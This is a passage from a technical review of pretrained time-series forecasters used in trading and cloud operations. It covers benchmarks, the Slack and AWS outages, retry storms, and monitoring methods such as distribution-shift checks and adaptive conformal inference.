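The last policy can do harm because it ignores the overall size of the forecasts. Forecasts of +0.01%, 0 and −0.01% lead to the same trades as forecasts of +1%, 0 and −1%. If the tiny differences are noise, the fund pays trading costs for nothing, and its orders still move prices. If they contain some information, the policy can be profitable. When Wan and colleagues applied it to the small network's forecasts, the ratio of average return to the standard deviation of returns was 0.052 with squared-error training and 0.170 with a version of CalibRank. Neither ratio accounts for trading costs or price impact.

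### What do regulators say about shared models?

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (April 2025) warned that more advanced AI trading strategies could lead firms to take increasingly correlated positions and act alike under stress, and that weaknesses in widely used models could make many firms misjudge the same risks. But it found that autonomous AI trading models did not yet appear to be widely deployed. Firms mostly used established techniques, such as decision trees, to improve the predictions behind their strategies.

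The available figures are more about interest in AI than about herding, the tendency of traders to act alike. The Bank cites an International Monetary Fund (IMF) report that found more than half of the patents filed by high-frequency or algorithmic trading firms now relate to AI. In the Bank's own 2024 survey, about half of responding financial firms said they only partly understood the AI they used. Neither figure shows how many firms trade on the same model.

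A year later the assessment had changed little. In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, a letter to a parliamentary committee, Bank deputy governor Breeden (2026) writes that firms had not yet adopted advanced AI in a way that would threaten the financial system, though the risk could grow rapidly. Breeden says the Bank is working with counterparts abroad to simulate when AI trading agents would herd, but reports no results. In October 2025 the Financial Stability Board, which brings together regulators from the G20 countries, published a report on monitoring AI adoption. The board also made sound practices for using AI a priority for 2026.

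These warnings concern AI in general. The Bank notes that open-source models could make firms less dependent on a few suppliers, and the same applies to downloadable forecasters. But if many firms download the same weights, they may still make the same trades.

### Does competition keep traders different?

A trader has a reason to avoid a forecast that everyone else uses, because other traders' orders move the price before the trader can profit. The simulated reversal rule earned an average of 1.38% a day in 1995, before trading costs, but only 0.13% in the first eight months of 2007. Khandani and Lo attribute the decline partly to competition. Competition should push funds towards new data and methods, and to some extent it does. In July 2007, for example, simulated portfolios of shares that looked cheap lost money while portfolios of shares with strong recent performance gained.

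Competition can make a crowded strategy more fragile before funds abandon it, because funds can respond to lower returns by borrowing more. If the return falls to a tenth of its former level, a fund needs about ten times the leverage to earn as much on its capital. Khandani and Lo list rising leverage among the likely reasons that the losses of August 2007 were so large.

Traders can act differently even when their models make similar forecast errors. Each model's error is measured against the same outcome, which inflates the correlation between errors, especially when forecasts are almost flat. Two models with an amplitude of 0.027 would have an error correlation above 0.99 even if they ranked the shares in opposite orders, which would lead to opposite trades. The high error correlations that Das and colleagues found on share prices are therefore weak evidence of herding. A regulator would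 learn more by comparing the positions of firms that use the same model, which no published study appears to have done.

Traders with different time horizons can stabilize a market if the patient ones buy what others are forced to sell. Khandani and Lo's 2008 paper estimates that in the week of the 2007 losses, simulated market making was more profitable the longer a trader could hold the shares. Longer-term buyers also stepped in on 6 May 2010, but too slowly to absorb the selling. They bought about 50,000 contracts net in the 13 minutes in which longer-term sellers sold more than 80,000.

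Funds with different forecasts can also act alike when they share constraints. In 2007, the losses spread from computer-driven funds to funds that chose shares in other ways, because falling prices triggered their loss limits too.

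## What do failures in cloud and IT operations show?

Large online services run on thousands of servers, and software makes many routine decisions about them automatically. AIOps (artificial intelligence for IT operations) uses machine learning to monitor such systems, detect faults and sometimes repair them. Researchers have tested pretrained forecasters on cloud data and, in two of the studies below, used the forecasts to make simulated decisions. The outages below are real, but they involved simpler automation.

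### Reacting to load or predicting it

*Predictive Autoscaling in Cloud-Native and Federated Cloud-Edge Computing Environments* (Kumar, Verma and Buyya, 2026) describes automated scaling as a four-step loop of monitoring, analysing, planning and executing. A reactive autoscaler acts when a measurement such as processor use crosses a threshold, while a predictive one acts on a forecast.

Suppose the load climbs by 100 requests per second every five minutes, each server handles 100, and new servers need ten minutes to start. A reactive autoscaler that orders just enough servers for the current load will be two servers short throughout the climb. A predictive autoscaler can order those two in advance, but if its forecast is wrong, it can also order servers that aren't needed or remove servers just before the load climbs.

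### The Huawei Cloud test

*Performance of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models on Cloud Data* (Toner, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested whether pretrained models could forecast requests to run customers' programs in four Huawei data centres. The data comprised 50 series, recorded every five minutes for 30 days. Six models received up to 520 readings, about 43 hours, and forecast between two and a half and 28 hours ahead.

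The researchers compared the models with two simple methods: a linear model refitted every 200 steps on all the data so far, and a seasonal rule that repeats the previous day. The table shows the MASE at the shortest horizon (lower is better).

| Method | Centre 1 | Centre 2 | Centre 3 | Centre 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 1.40 | 1.17 | 1.08 | 1.58 |
| Seasonal rule | 1.58 | 1.23 | 1.18 | 1.35 |
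| VisionTS | 1.76 | 1.69 | 1.51 | 1.62 |
| Tiny Time Mixer | 1.60 | 1.84 | 1.75 | 2.62 |
| Moirai | 1.97 | 2.44 | 2.19 | 2.84 |
| Chronos | 2.46 | 2.45 | 2.04 | 2.95 |
| TimesFM | 3.02 | 2.77 | 2.18 | 2.73 |
| Mamba4Cast | 2.84 | 3.21 | 2.50 | 3.55 |

The seasonal rule beat all six models in every data centre and at every horizon. The linear model did almost as well, although VisionTS beat it in five of the 12 comparisons. VisionTS learned from photographs rather than time series, and its success came mostly from reproducing the seasonal rule's forecasts. In the first data centre, the median correlation between its forecasts and the rule's was 0.9992.

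Some forecasts were also erratic. In one example, Moirai's forecast was reasonable at one step, chaotic five minutes later and reasonable again five minutes after that, although its input had barely changed. An autoscaler that removed servers because of the bad forecast would need ten minutes to replace them. In another example, three models missed an obvious daily cycle and a fourth missed its spikes.

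Parts of the test's design put the models at a disadvantage. Toner and colleagues used the smallest version of Chronos and a small version of Moirai, and the 43-hour window covered less than two full days. They also excluded highly random series, which made the data better suited to a rule that repeats the previous day's values.

### Do newer models do better?

*CloudCons*, a benchmark by Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), includes the closest retest. It uses the same Huawei data release, along with records from Microsoft Azure and Google. On the Huawei data, Chronos-2 had a MASE of 0.752, TimesFM 2.5 had 0.789 and the first version of Toto had 0.881, while the best of three automatically fitted statistical models had 0.987. These scores are not comparable with those in the table above because the two studies scale the error differently. *CloudCons* leaves out the two methods that performed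 best in the earlier test, so newer models may still perform worse than those methods.

Training on similar data may explain part of the improvement. According to Toner and colleagues, none of their six models was trained on cloud demand data. The training data that Ansari and colleagues list for Chronos-2 include up to 100,000 series each from Alibaba, Azure and Google's Borg system. Two of those three companies also supplied data for CloudCons, though from later years.

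Toto 2.0 does well on BOOM, Datadog's benchmark of monitoring data. *A Verifier from the Past* (2026) recalculated the published scores and obtained a MASE of 0.585 for a mid-sized Toto 2.0, 0.672 for Moirai 2.0 and 0.733 for Chronos-Bolt. Datadog built the benchmark and trained Toto on its own telemetry, so Toto's lead is weak evidence about other companies' data. But Chronos-Bolt, a 2024 model, also beat the seasonal baseline, so the age of the models does not fully explain the Huawei result, and the kind of series matters too. Running the newer models on Toner and colleagues' four public datasets would help separate the effect of model age from that of the kind of series.

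### Do better forecasts lead to better placement?

CloudCons also tests what happens when software acts on the forecasts. A cloud provider saves money by packing many virtual machines (VMs), the simulated computers that customers rent, onto few physical ones. In the benchmark, each model forecasts every VM's processor use for the next 24 hours. An optimizer then assigns the VMs to as few physical machines as possible without letting forecast demand exceed any machine's capacity. A simulation replays the recorded demand and counts how often a machine is overloaded.

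More accurate models did not reliably produce better placements. The results below are averages over four optimization methods.

| Data | Model | MASE | Capacity used | Time overloaded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei | Chronos-2 | 0.752 | 95.4% | 18.7% |
| Huawei | AutoARIMA (statistical) | 1.027 | 95.3% | 19.5% |
| Google, regular daily cycle | Moirai 2.0 | 0.852 | 63.7% | 8.3% |
| Google, regular daily cycle | AutoETS (statistical) | 0.987 | 63.7% | 3.8% |

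On the Huawei data, Chronos-2's error was 27% smaller than AutoARIMA's, but the two models led to almost equally good VM placements. On the Google data, Moirai 2.0 was more accurate than AutoETS but led to more than twice as much overload. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to Moirai 2.0 underestimating the combined peak of the VMs on a machine, which some less accurate models captured.

The mismatch may be smaller than it looks. The accuracy scores include five-minute and half-hourly data, and for hourly data they extend at most 12 hours ahead, while the placements rely on hourly forecasts for 24 hours. A model's MASE therefore does not quite measure the accuracy of the forecasts that the optimizer used. The Google test with the daily cycle also involved only 68 VMs.

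A better optimizer can make forecast errors more harmful. The exact solver packed the machines most tightly, which led to severe overloads on Azure's bursty data. A simpler packing rule left some capacity unused, which served as a safety margin. An optimizer that selects VMs because they seem to fit together also tends to select those whose peaks the model has underestimated.

Forecasting a higher percentile restores some of the margin, as one would expect, since having too few servers does more harm than having spares. With one simple packing rule, only a few models kept overloads below 1% of the time, and only when the optimizer used at least the 80th percentile.

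Prediction intervals for a whole machine were less reliable than the individual forecasts might suggest. Zhang and colleagues calculated them by drawing a random value for each VM independently and adding the values, which ignores the possibility that the VMs could all become busy at once. Chronos-2's 95% intervals contained 92.5% of outcomes on the Huawei data but only 88.1% on the Google data with the shared daily cycle. Toto's contained 98.6% on the Huawei data, but they were about four times as wide as Chronos-2's.

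### CloudAdv and the engineer's approval

*CLOUDADV* (Bell, Carfi and colleagues, 2026) tests CloudAdv, a system that recommends a size for each virtual machine, on seven VMs in real use. Chronos-2 forecasts each machine's demand, a fixed rule narrows the options, and a language model writes the recommendation. An engineer then accepts, postpones or overrides it. CloudAdv is thus an AI agent that uses forecasts in operations but has no authority to act on them.

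The rule takes the 95th percentile of past demand and the 95th percentile of forecast demand, and uses the larger. For processors,

required capacity = (larger percentile / 0.85) × current capacity

so that the chosen machine has some room to spare. Suppose a VM has eight processors, with a past percentile of 30% and a forecast of 20%. The requirement is (0.30 / 0.85) × 8, or about 2.8 processors, and the rule selects a machine with four. If the forecast were 50%, the requirement would be 4.7 and the VM would keep its eight. The rule also never halves a machine's capacity more than once in a single recommendation.

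This rule keeps a machine at least as large as its history justifies, even when the forecast is too low. A forecast that is too high can only waste money. The rule protects against many of the failures described earlier, such as a missed spike, but it does not help when demand rises above anything in the history and the model fails to predict it.

In the simulation, the recommendations reduced the monthly cost of the seven machines by 52.9%, from about $1,503 to $708. The rule would have reached many of the same decisions from past demand alone, and Bell and colleagues did not test a version without forecasts, so it is unclear how much of the saving came from Chronos-2. Recommendations based on another forecaster, trained separately for each machine, were very similar. Part of the saving also came from switching to cheaper types of machine. The paper describes one of the seven machines as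 unchanged, but its cost table lists a saving of $41 a month from changing that machine's type.

Demand would have exceeded the recommended capacity at most 1.5% of the time on any downgraded machine, or about two and a half hours a week. Some of the shortfalls were large. On one machine, the worst 5% of processor overloads were at least 85.6 percentage points above full capacity, and memory shortages reached 7.7 GB on a recommended size of 8 GB.

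The exceedance figures cover nearly the whole 196-day record, including data available to the sizing rule, so they may understate the risk on new data. An engineer reviewed 17 of the 168 recommendations and accepted all of them, but checked only whether each followed the rule, and no machine was resized. Bell and colleagues recommend that engineers review the proposed changes, especially when a change would reduce memory or when a system has recently changed.

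### Slack, January 2021: waiting looked like idleness

On 4 January 2021, a network fault took down the messaging service Slack. According to Slack, its autoscaler used processor load and the share of worker threads in use. Each worker thread handles one request.

1. **Fault.** An overloaded part of the AWS network began to lose data, so Slack's servers waited longer for replies from other systems.
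2. **Misread signal.** A waiting thread needs little processor time. Processor use fell, and the autoscaler removed servers just as the morning's traffic arrived.
3. **Reversal.** Waiting threads still counted as in use. As more of them piled up, the autoscaler changed direction and tried to add 1,200 servers within about 15 minutes.
4. **Failed rescue.** The service that prepares new servers depended on the same faulty network and ran into its own limits. Many of the new servers never worked, but they still counted towards the maximum fleet size and so blocked further additions.

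Engineers manually turned off the automatic removal of servers, partly because it was shutting down the machines they were using to investigate. They also had to work without their usual dashboards, which relied on the faulty network.

Slack reports that in an earlier incident, slow database requests kept its workers occupied, and the autoscaler responded to the thread signal by increasing the number of servers by 75%. In both incidents the servers were waiting for something else, but the processor signal suggested there were too many servers and the thread signal too few.

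No forecasting error caused either response. The autoscaler's processor readings were correct, but they did not measure demand. A pretrained forecaster given those readings could have predicted the next one perfectly and still recommended removing the same servers.

But better forecasting might have prevented the original fault. When people return from the holidays, Slack's traffic jumps overnight from its lowest level of the year to one of its highest, and this time AWS's network equipment did not scale up fast enough. Slack responded by setting a calendar reminder to ask AWS for extra capacity in advance. A forecaster might anticipate such a jump if the user supplied holiday dates as a covariate.

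### AWS, October 2025: an old plan replaced a new one

On 19 and 20 October 2025, a failure in Amazon's DynamoDB database disrupted many AWS services for more than 14 hours. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces it to the software that maintains the database's entries in DNS, the system that translates domain names into IP addresses. One program, the Planner, regularly produces plans for distributing traffic, and three copies of another, the Enactor, apply them.

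One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in use and began to apply it, but was unusually delayed. Meanwhile the Planner produced newer plans, and a second Enactor applied one of them. The first Enactor then overwrote this newer plan with its old one, because it had checked the plan's age only at the start. The second Enactor's clean-up routine then deleted the old plan, which removed every address for the database in that region. The automation could not repair the damage, so engineers had to repair it by hand.

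The old plan may have been suitable when the Planner made it. A plan based on a forecast can go stale in the same way. If an autoscaler calculates at 03:00 that 20 servers are enough, and a delayed program applies that number at 08:00, the service can fail even though the forecast for 03:00 was correct. A monitor that scores only forecasts would record no error.

Automatic repair caused further trouble later that morning. AWS's load balancers distribute traffic among servers and remove any that fail health checks. Some new servers failed only because their network settings had not arrived yet. The checks alternated between failure and success, and the software took working capacity out of service. At 9:36 AM, engineers switched off the automatic removal, and connection errors subsided. AWS later announced a limit on how much capacity one load balancer can remove.

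### Why can an overload outlast its cause?

In a metastable failure, a temporary problem pushes a system into an overload that then sustains itself. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) identified 21 likely cases in hundreds of public incident reports. At least four of the 15 major AWS outages in the preceding decade were metastable. In more than half of the cases studied, retries kept the failure going.

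*Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu et al., 2026) simulates such a "retry storm". Clients send 30 requests per time step to a server that can process 35, and they resend any request that gets no reply within four steps. If a brief surge leaves more than about 140 requests in the queue, which is four steps of work, each new request waits longer than four steps. Clients then send every request again, so 60 requests arrive per step and the queue grows. Once waits pass eight steps, clients send a third copy. The surge has ended and clients still want only 30 replies per step, but the server spends much of its time answering requests it has already answered.

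The AWS outage included a similar failure. When the database recovered at 2:25 AM, the system that manages Amazon's physical servers had to renew its leases (temporary claims that expire unless renewed) on those servers. It had so many to renew that leases expired before it could finish, and each expiry created more work. Engineers had to limit incoming work and restart machines, and the leases were not fully restored until 5:28 AM, three hours after the original problem had ended.

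Each part of such a system can behave sensibly by itself, as in the flash crash. Farahbakhsh and colleagues also describe a failure at a large gaming platform that appeared as oscillation in the number of active servers rather than as overload. Adding a forecaster and an autoscaler creates more opportunities for such interactions between parts.

### What would a forecaster learn from a retry storm?

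Huang and colleagues distinguish the load that clients create from the load on the system once retries are included. A forecaster's input depends on which of these the meter records. The table shows a deduction, rather than an experimental result, about how a model that continues the latest readings would behave in the simulated retry storm.

| What the meter counts | Reading per step | Effect of acting on the forecast |
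|---|---|---|
| Each client request once | 30 | Capacity stays at 35 and the overload continues |
| Every arrival, including retries | 60 or more | The autoscaler adds servers, which may end the overload |
| Useful replies | Close to 0 | The autoscaler removes servers and makes the overload worse |

The figure for useful replies is based on *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025), which finds that useful work can stay near zero long after the trigger is gone.

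Like the stuck sensor's readings, readings from a retry storm can cause errors after the system recovers. A model that copies the previous day would predict a surge or a collapse in demand at the hour of the storm, depending on what the meter counts. Fine-tuning on these readings could make the false pattern last longer. Engineers can avoid this by labelling retries and counting each client request once.

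An accurate demand forecast is not enough to choose the number of servers. A capacity of 35 requests per step is sufficient for a demand of 30 in normal operation, but far too small once a retry storm has begun. Farahbakhsh and colleagues show that longer pauses between retries, or serving new requests before repeated ones, can prevent the storm without any forecast. Spare capacity also helps. A fleet that could process 70 requests per step would clear the queue as long as clients sent each request only twice, but a predictive autoscaler that correctly forecasts a demand of 30 would provision only about half that capacity.

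## Can monitoring tell when a forecaster has become unreliable?

An unreliable forecast usually looks normal. For example, 4,200 requests per second is plausible whether the model has followed the data correctly or copied an outdated pattern. Operators therefore use monitors, programs that raise an alarm when the data, the model or the results depart from normal. How soon a monitor can raise an alarm depends on which of these it checks. The delays below are for the autoscaling example, in which the service reads the load every five minutes and forecasts it ten minutes ahead.

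| What the monitor watches | Example of a check | Earliest useful alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Compare recent readings with those of a normal week | Immediately for an impossible value, hours for a change in the usual pattern |
| Internal representations | Classify the numbers that the network computes from its window | About five hours, if the check needs 64 new readings |
| Forecast errors | Compare each forecast with the outcome | Ten minutes for one error, longer to rule out bad luck |
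| Interval coverage | Count the outcomes outside the 90% intervals | Just under two hours, if the check needs 20 outcomes |
| Results of actions | Count failed requests or idle servers | Minutes after the servers start |

Only monitors that check a forecaster's inputs or internal representations can raise an alarm before the outcome is known. The others score forecasts against outcomes, so with day-ahead forecasts they have to wait a day.

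A single miss is weak evidence of a drop in coverage, because 90% intervals should miss one outcome in ten. Suppose a monitor raises an alarm when at least five of the last 20 outcomes fall outside their intervals. If coverage drops to 55%, as Chronos-Bolt's did when freeway traffic changed regime, this rule detects the drop 98% of the time. It also raises an alarm 4% of the time when coverage is still 90%, or about 12 times a day at 288 forecasts a day. Both percentages assume that misses are independent.

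Most of the evidence below comes from tests of pretrained forecasters in which no action followed the forecast.

### Does a larger shift mean a larger loss of accuracy?

Many input monitors measure how far recent data have moved from reference data, and treat a larger distance as a greater danger. Bishi, Okonkwo and Okunoye (2026), in *Severe but Harmless*, tested this assumption for Chronos-2 and TimesFM 2.5 on traffic speeds in Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area and on vehicle counts in San Diego. In each dataset they examined three shifts: from weekdays to weekends, from peak to off-peak hours, and from most of the sensors to a group in another location. They measured the severity of each shift in three ways:

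- **Wasserstein-1 distance** is the average amount by which readings must change to turn one distribution into the other.
- **The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic** is the largest gap between the shares of readings that lie below any given value.
- **Mean difference** is the gap between the two averages.

The table shows the Wasserstein-1 distance and the change in each model's mean absolute error (MAE). The distances are in miles per hour for the first two datasets and in vehicles per 15 minutes for San Diego, so they are comparable only within a dataset.

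| Dataset | Shift | Distance | Chronos-2 error | TimesFM error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | Weekend | 4.3 | −2% | −5% |
| Los Angeles | Off-peak | 6.8 | −28% | −36% |
| Los Angeles | Location | 5.5 | +19% | +21% |
| Bay Area | Weekend | 4.2 | −51% | −48% |
| Bay Area | Off-peak | 7.4 | −53% | −55% |
| Bay Area | Location | 3.5 | −20% | −20% |
| San Diego | Weekend | 55.1 | +29% | +8% |
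| San Diego | Off-peak | 142.2 | −34% | −35% |
| San Diego | Location | 92.6 | −26% | −26% |

In each dataset, the distance was largest for off-peak hours, when both models became more accurate. The worst failure, on San Diego weekends, had the smallest distance in its dataset by all three measures, so an operator who investigated the largest shifts first would have checked it last.

Across the nine shifts, the rank correlation between Wasserstein-1 distance and loss of accuracy was −0.47 (p = 0.20). This does not show that larger shifts are safer, because with nine cases only a correlation beyond about ±0.7 would be statistically significant, and off-peak traffic may be easier to forecast. When Bishi and colleagues measured accuracy relative to a historical average to allow for differences in difficulty, the correlation was almost zero, although San Diego weekends were still the worst case.

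The result also depends on the error measure. Chronos-2's absolute error fell in San Diego's off-peak hours, but its percentage error rose by 63% because there were fewer vehicles. An operator who cares about percentage errors would consider that shift harmful, and a warning based on the distance would have been correct.

### Why instance normalization leads to false alarms

Instance normalization explains why a large distance can be harmless. If m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the window x, and g is the network, the forecast is

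f(x) = s × g((x − m) / s) + m

Now multiply every reading by a positive number a and add b. The mean becomes a × m + b and the standard deviation becomes a × s. The rescaled window is

(a × x + b − a × m − b) / (a × s) = (x − m) / s

which is the same as before, so the network's output is also the same. Reversing the rescaling gives

f(a × x + b) = a × s × g((x − m) / s) + a × m + b = a × f(x) + b

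The forecast therefore follows any change of level or scale exactly. Suppose the autoscaling service gains a customer who adds a steady 3,000 requests per second. Once every reading in the window includes the extra load, each forecast is 3,000 higher and the errors are unchanged. But the Wasserstein-1 distance from the old readings is 3,000, six times the window's standard deviation of 500, so a monitor that compares raw readings raises a false alarm. If the load doubles instead, the errors double too and so stay the same relative to the load.

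Bishi and colleagues confirmed this property in the released models. Doubling every reading in a window of real data exactly doubled Chronos-2's forecasts. Adding 1,000 to every reading changed the model's error by 0.78%, which they attribute to rounding.

The proof applies only once the whole window has changed. For the first 43 hours after the new customer arrives, the window contains both the old level and the new one, so its shape is different and the forecasts may be less accurate. An alarm during that time could be justified.

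The proof also does not explain why the distances missed the weekend failure. Standardizing each window before measuring the distance did not help (the correlation was −0.56), probably because all three distances ignore the order of the readings. If the morning peak moves to the afternoon, the distribution of readings stays the same, but a forecast that repeats the old pattern will be wrong.

### Why were Saturdays so difficult?

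Chronos-2's weekend failure in San Diego occurred mostly on Saturdays, when its error was 67% higher than on weekdays, compared with only 2% higher on Sundays. The length of the window may explain the difference. It held 512 readings, or 128 hours, so at noon on Saturday it reached back only to early Monday and contained no weekend traffic except that morning's. By Sunday it included a full Saturday. An eight-day window would include the previous Saturday, and Chronos-2 accepts far longer ones, but Bishi and colleagues tried only shorter windows, of 48 and 24 hours. Neither brought the error below that of the historical average.

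They also tried to adapt Chronos-2 during use. Their method added a small set of weights and updated them once on each new window, without using any future values. They had prepared it on weekday data, where it reduced the pinball loss by 13%. On weekends it increased that loss by 8% and raised the MAE from 26.14 to 27.80 vehicles per 15 minutes, although they had predicted that it would remove at least a tenth of the weekend degradation.

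A simpler method chose the model by timestamp. For weekdays and for weekends, this rule, called a router, picked the model with the lowest error on separate validation data for those days.

| Method | MAE on San Diego weekends |
|---|---|
| Chronos-2 with adaptation | 27.80 |
| Chronos-2 | 26.14 |
| TimesFM | 23.82 |
| Timestamp router | 21.57 |
| Graph WaveNet, trained on San Diego data | 16.21 |

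The router selected Chronos-2 for weekdays and the historical average for weekends, so its weekend error of 21.57 is the historical average's error. This approach works only for regimes that are known in advance and have past data, so a calendar would not have helped with Winter Storm Elliott. Having weekends in the training data mattered more than the amount of data. With training sets of equal size, Graph WaveNet had an error of 15.35 if its data included weekends and 29.27 if they did not.

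The study covers only traffic and two pretrained forecasters. Grouping the sensors differently changed the San Diego location result from an improvement to a loss. TimesFM's weekend loss is also uncertain because its 95% interval, −2% to 20%, includes zero, while Chronos-2's runs from 13% to 45%.

### When distance does predict error

Chen, Mehra and colleagues (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Measuring Time-Series Dataset Similarity using Wasserstein Distance*. Using 30 datasets from fields such as electricity, traffic and web visits, they trained a forecaster on one dataset, tested it on the others, and compared its error on each with that dataset's distance from the training dataset. For the two training datasets they highlight, the correlation between error and distance was above 0.60.

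Bishi and colleagues reply that differences in level and scale probably matter more between datasets than within one. This explanation is incomplete because Chen and colleagues had already rescaled every dataset to lie between 0 and 1. Chen and colleagues also used a different distance, which took account of the order of readings by comparing the averages and correlations of 48-step sequences.

The two studies also address different questions. A company choosing a model's training data could use the distance between datasets, but that distance would not necessarily identify the model's worst day of the week. The models used the Lag-Llama and PatchTST designs, and each was trained from scratch on a single dataset rather than pretrained on many. For a model trained on Uber pickups, the correlation was negative.

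### Can the model's own representations reveal a change?

A network converts each window of readings into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarizes it. Choi, Shook and Dubrawski tested how well embeddings reveal a change in *Non-Stationarity in the Embedding Space of Time Series Foundation Models* (2026). They generated artificial windows of 128 readings. Some had no change, some had a jump in the mean or a change in the variance halfway through, and some had a steady trend. They then used a linear classifier to identify the type of window from its embedding.

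The table below shows F1 scores averaged over the four types. A perfect score is 1, and random guessing gives about 0.25. The last two rows show classifiers that used ordinary statistics instead of embeddings.

| Input to the classifier | Strong change | Change at 25% strength | Change at 12% strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 embedding | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| MOMENT embedding | 0.89 | 0.62 | 0.37 |
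| TOTEM embedding | 0.74 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| Summary statistics, such as mean and range | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| The same, plus slope and other measures of order | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.38 |

For strong changes, ordinary statistics worked better than any embedding. For weaker changes, Chronos-2 had a small advantage that grew with longer windows. With 512 readings, it scored 0.64 on the weakest changes, against 0.50 for the better set of statistics. As the changes weakened, those in variance remained the easiest to detect with Chronos-2 and MOMENT, while TOTEM soon failed to distinguish jumps in the mean from no change.

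These results suggest that embeddings can supplement simple checks but not replace them. The classifier had labelled examples of every type of change, which an operator would rarely have. Choi and colleagues did not test whether the changes made forecasts worse, so an embedding monitor could raise false alarms about harmless shifts, as a distance-based monitor can. Because of instance normalization, a jump in level is visible only while the window contains both levels. In the autoscaling example, a monitor that does not detect the jump within 43 hours will probably never detect it.

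### Why do error monitors raise false alarms?

Forecast errors measure reliability more directly than inputs do, but they are not independent. If a forecaster predicts the next 96 steps at every step, two consecutive forecasts share 95 outcomes. One strange reading then affects the scores of 96 forecasts, and a monitor may mistake this for a lasting problem.

Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Premise Is the Problem*, measured the effect with a statistical test designed to raise a false alarm in at most 5% of runs, however long they last. The guarantee assumes that the order of the scores carries no information. In simulations where nothing changed, the test raised an alarm in two or three of 60 runs when each forecast was scored on new outcomes, and in 58 or 59 when the outcomes overlapped.

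Scoring only every 96th forecast removes the overlap but delays the alarm. In tests on recorded data, such a monitor detected an artificially added lasting change in 43 of 45 runs, but it also raised an alarm in 8 of 45 runs without an added change. Its median delay was 405 or 501 steps, depending on how soon the outcomes arrived. With hourly data, that is about 17 or 21 days.

The same study supports running a shadow baseline, a second forecaster whose forecasts the software records but does not act on. Han and colleagues added an adaptive correction to TiRex, Chronos-2 and TimesFM 2.5 and kept an unmodified copy of each. After a lasting change, the correction adapted so quickly that a monitor tracking the corrected forecasts' errors raised no alarm within 960 steps in any of 45 runs. The same monitor detected the change in 28 of 45 runs when it tracked the unmodified copy's errors instead.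 Comparing the two sets of forecasts also shows whether the correction helps. With realistic delays in receiving outcomes, the corrected forecasts were less accurate in 29 of 30 comparisons.

### Adaptive conformal inference

A monitor can also adjust the prediction intervals instead of raising an alarm. Conformal prediction sets the width of an interval from past errors. If 90% of them were below 450, the forecast plus or minus 450 should contain about 90% of future outcomes, provided that future errors resemble past ones. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, drop that condition by widening the interval after each miss and narrowing it slightly after each success. The update rule is

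α_next = α_now + γ × (α − err)

Here α is the intended share of misses, such as 0.1, and err is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise. The experiments used a step size γ of 0.005. The next interval uses the (1 − α_next) quantile of past errors, so a smaller α_next makes it wider.

The method has a guarantee that requires no assumptions about the data. Over T forecasts, the actual share of misses differs from α by at most

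(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γ × T)

where α₁ is the starting value. The proof is short. If α_now falls below 0, the interval becomes infinite and cannot miss, so α_now rises again. If it exceeds 1, the interval is empty and must miss, so it falls. It therefore never moves more than γ outside the range from 0 to 1, which limits the sum of all the updates. Dividing that limit by γ × T gives the bound.

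With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, the bound is 181 / T. After a day of five-minute forecasts, it is 63 percentage points, which is too loose to guarantee almost anything. The bound falls to one percentage point after 18,100 forecasts, or about 63 days.

Coverage can therefore fail completely in the hours after a shift. Suppose past errors are spread evenly between 0 and 500 requests per second, so the interval starts at plus or minus 450. At 07:00 the regime changes and every error becomes 600. Each miss lowers α_now by 0.0045 and widens the interval by only 2.25 on each side. After 23 misses in a row, at about 08:55, α_now falls below 0 and the interval becomes infinite, so it contains the outcome but is useless for choosing the number of servers. Adding new errors to the past ones as they arrive only shortens the run to 19 misses.

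The day's average can hide this failure, because 29 misses in 288 forecasts still give the promised 90% coverage, even if 23 of them occurred in the two hours when the service most needed a warning. A step size ten times as large would reduce the run from 23 misses to three, but the intervals would fluctuate much more in normal conditions. The method also assumes that each outcome arrives before the next forecast, which is not true of day-ahead forecasts. Gibbs and Candès list delayed outcomes as an open problem.

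### Does it work for pretrained forecasters?

Pretrained forecasters often have good average coverage without any correction. *Beyond Accuracy* (Adler, Chang and colleagues, 2025) found that five of them were better calibrated than the baselines and were not consistently overconfident or underconfident. But *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026), which tested 14 zero-shot models, found substantial calibration errors that depend on the predicted value and disappear when averaged.

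Adaptive conformal inference mainly corrects average coverage. *Volatility-Corrected Prediction Intervals* (Cho and Matteson, 2026) applied it to Chronos, Moirai 2.0 and TimesFM 2.5 on bike rentals, river flow, electricity demand and air pollution. It brought average coverage to between 77% and 81%, against a target of 80%. Within stretches of 100 forecasts, however, coverage strayed further from the target than it did with the models' own intervals. For Chronos forecasts of electricity demand up to four steps ahead, the typical deviation from 80% was 15 percentage points with the adaptive method and 8 with the model's own intervals. If misses were independent, chance alone would produce a deviation of about 4 points. Coverage was less stable with the adaptive method in all 36 combinations of dataset, model and horizon.

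One weakness is that the update depends only on whether an outcome fell outside the interval, not on how far outside it fell. Cho and Matteson therefore propose a correction based on the size of recent errors, which reduced the deviation in the electricity example to 6 points. This correction, too, can respond only after the first large error.

On freeway traffic, Wang and colleagues found that the adaptive method raised coverage during regime changes by only 0.5 to 3.1 percentage points. Keeping a separate α for each regime gained 1.3 to 2.9 points, but an operator would have to guess the regime in advance.

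Monitoring the width of the model's prediction intervals doesn't require waiting for outcomes, but width can mislead when a covariate becomes unreliable after a clean history. In *When Time Series Foundation Models Fail Under Cross-Channel Dependence*, when such a covariate lost all its predictive value, the 80% intervals of Chronos-2 and TimesFM-3 contained only 45% of outcomes, yet they were about a quarter narrower than when the covariate had been useless from the start.

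### When a successful action looks like a false alarm

In a closed loop, even a monitor with perfect statistics can be wrong, because acting on a forecast changes the outcome used to score it. For example, the electricity retailer's cuts make a forecast of 150 MW look 50 MW too high, even if it would have been correct without the cuts.

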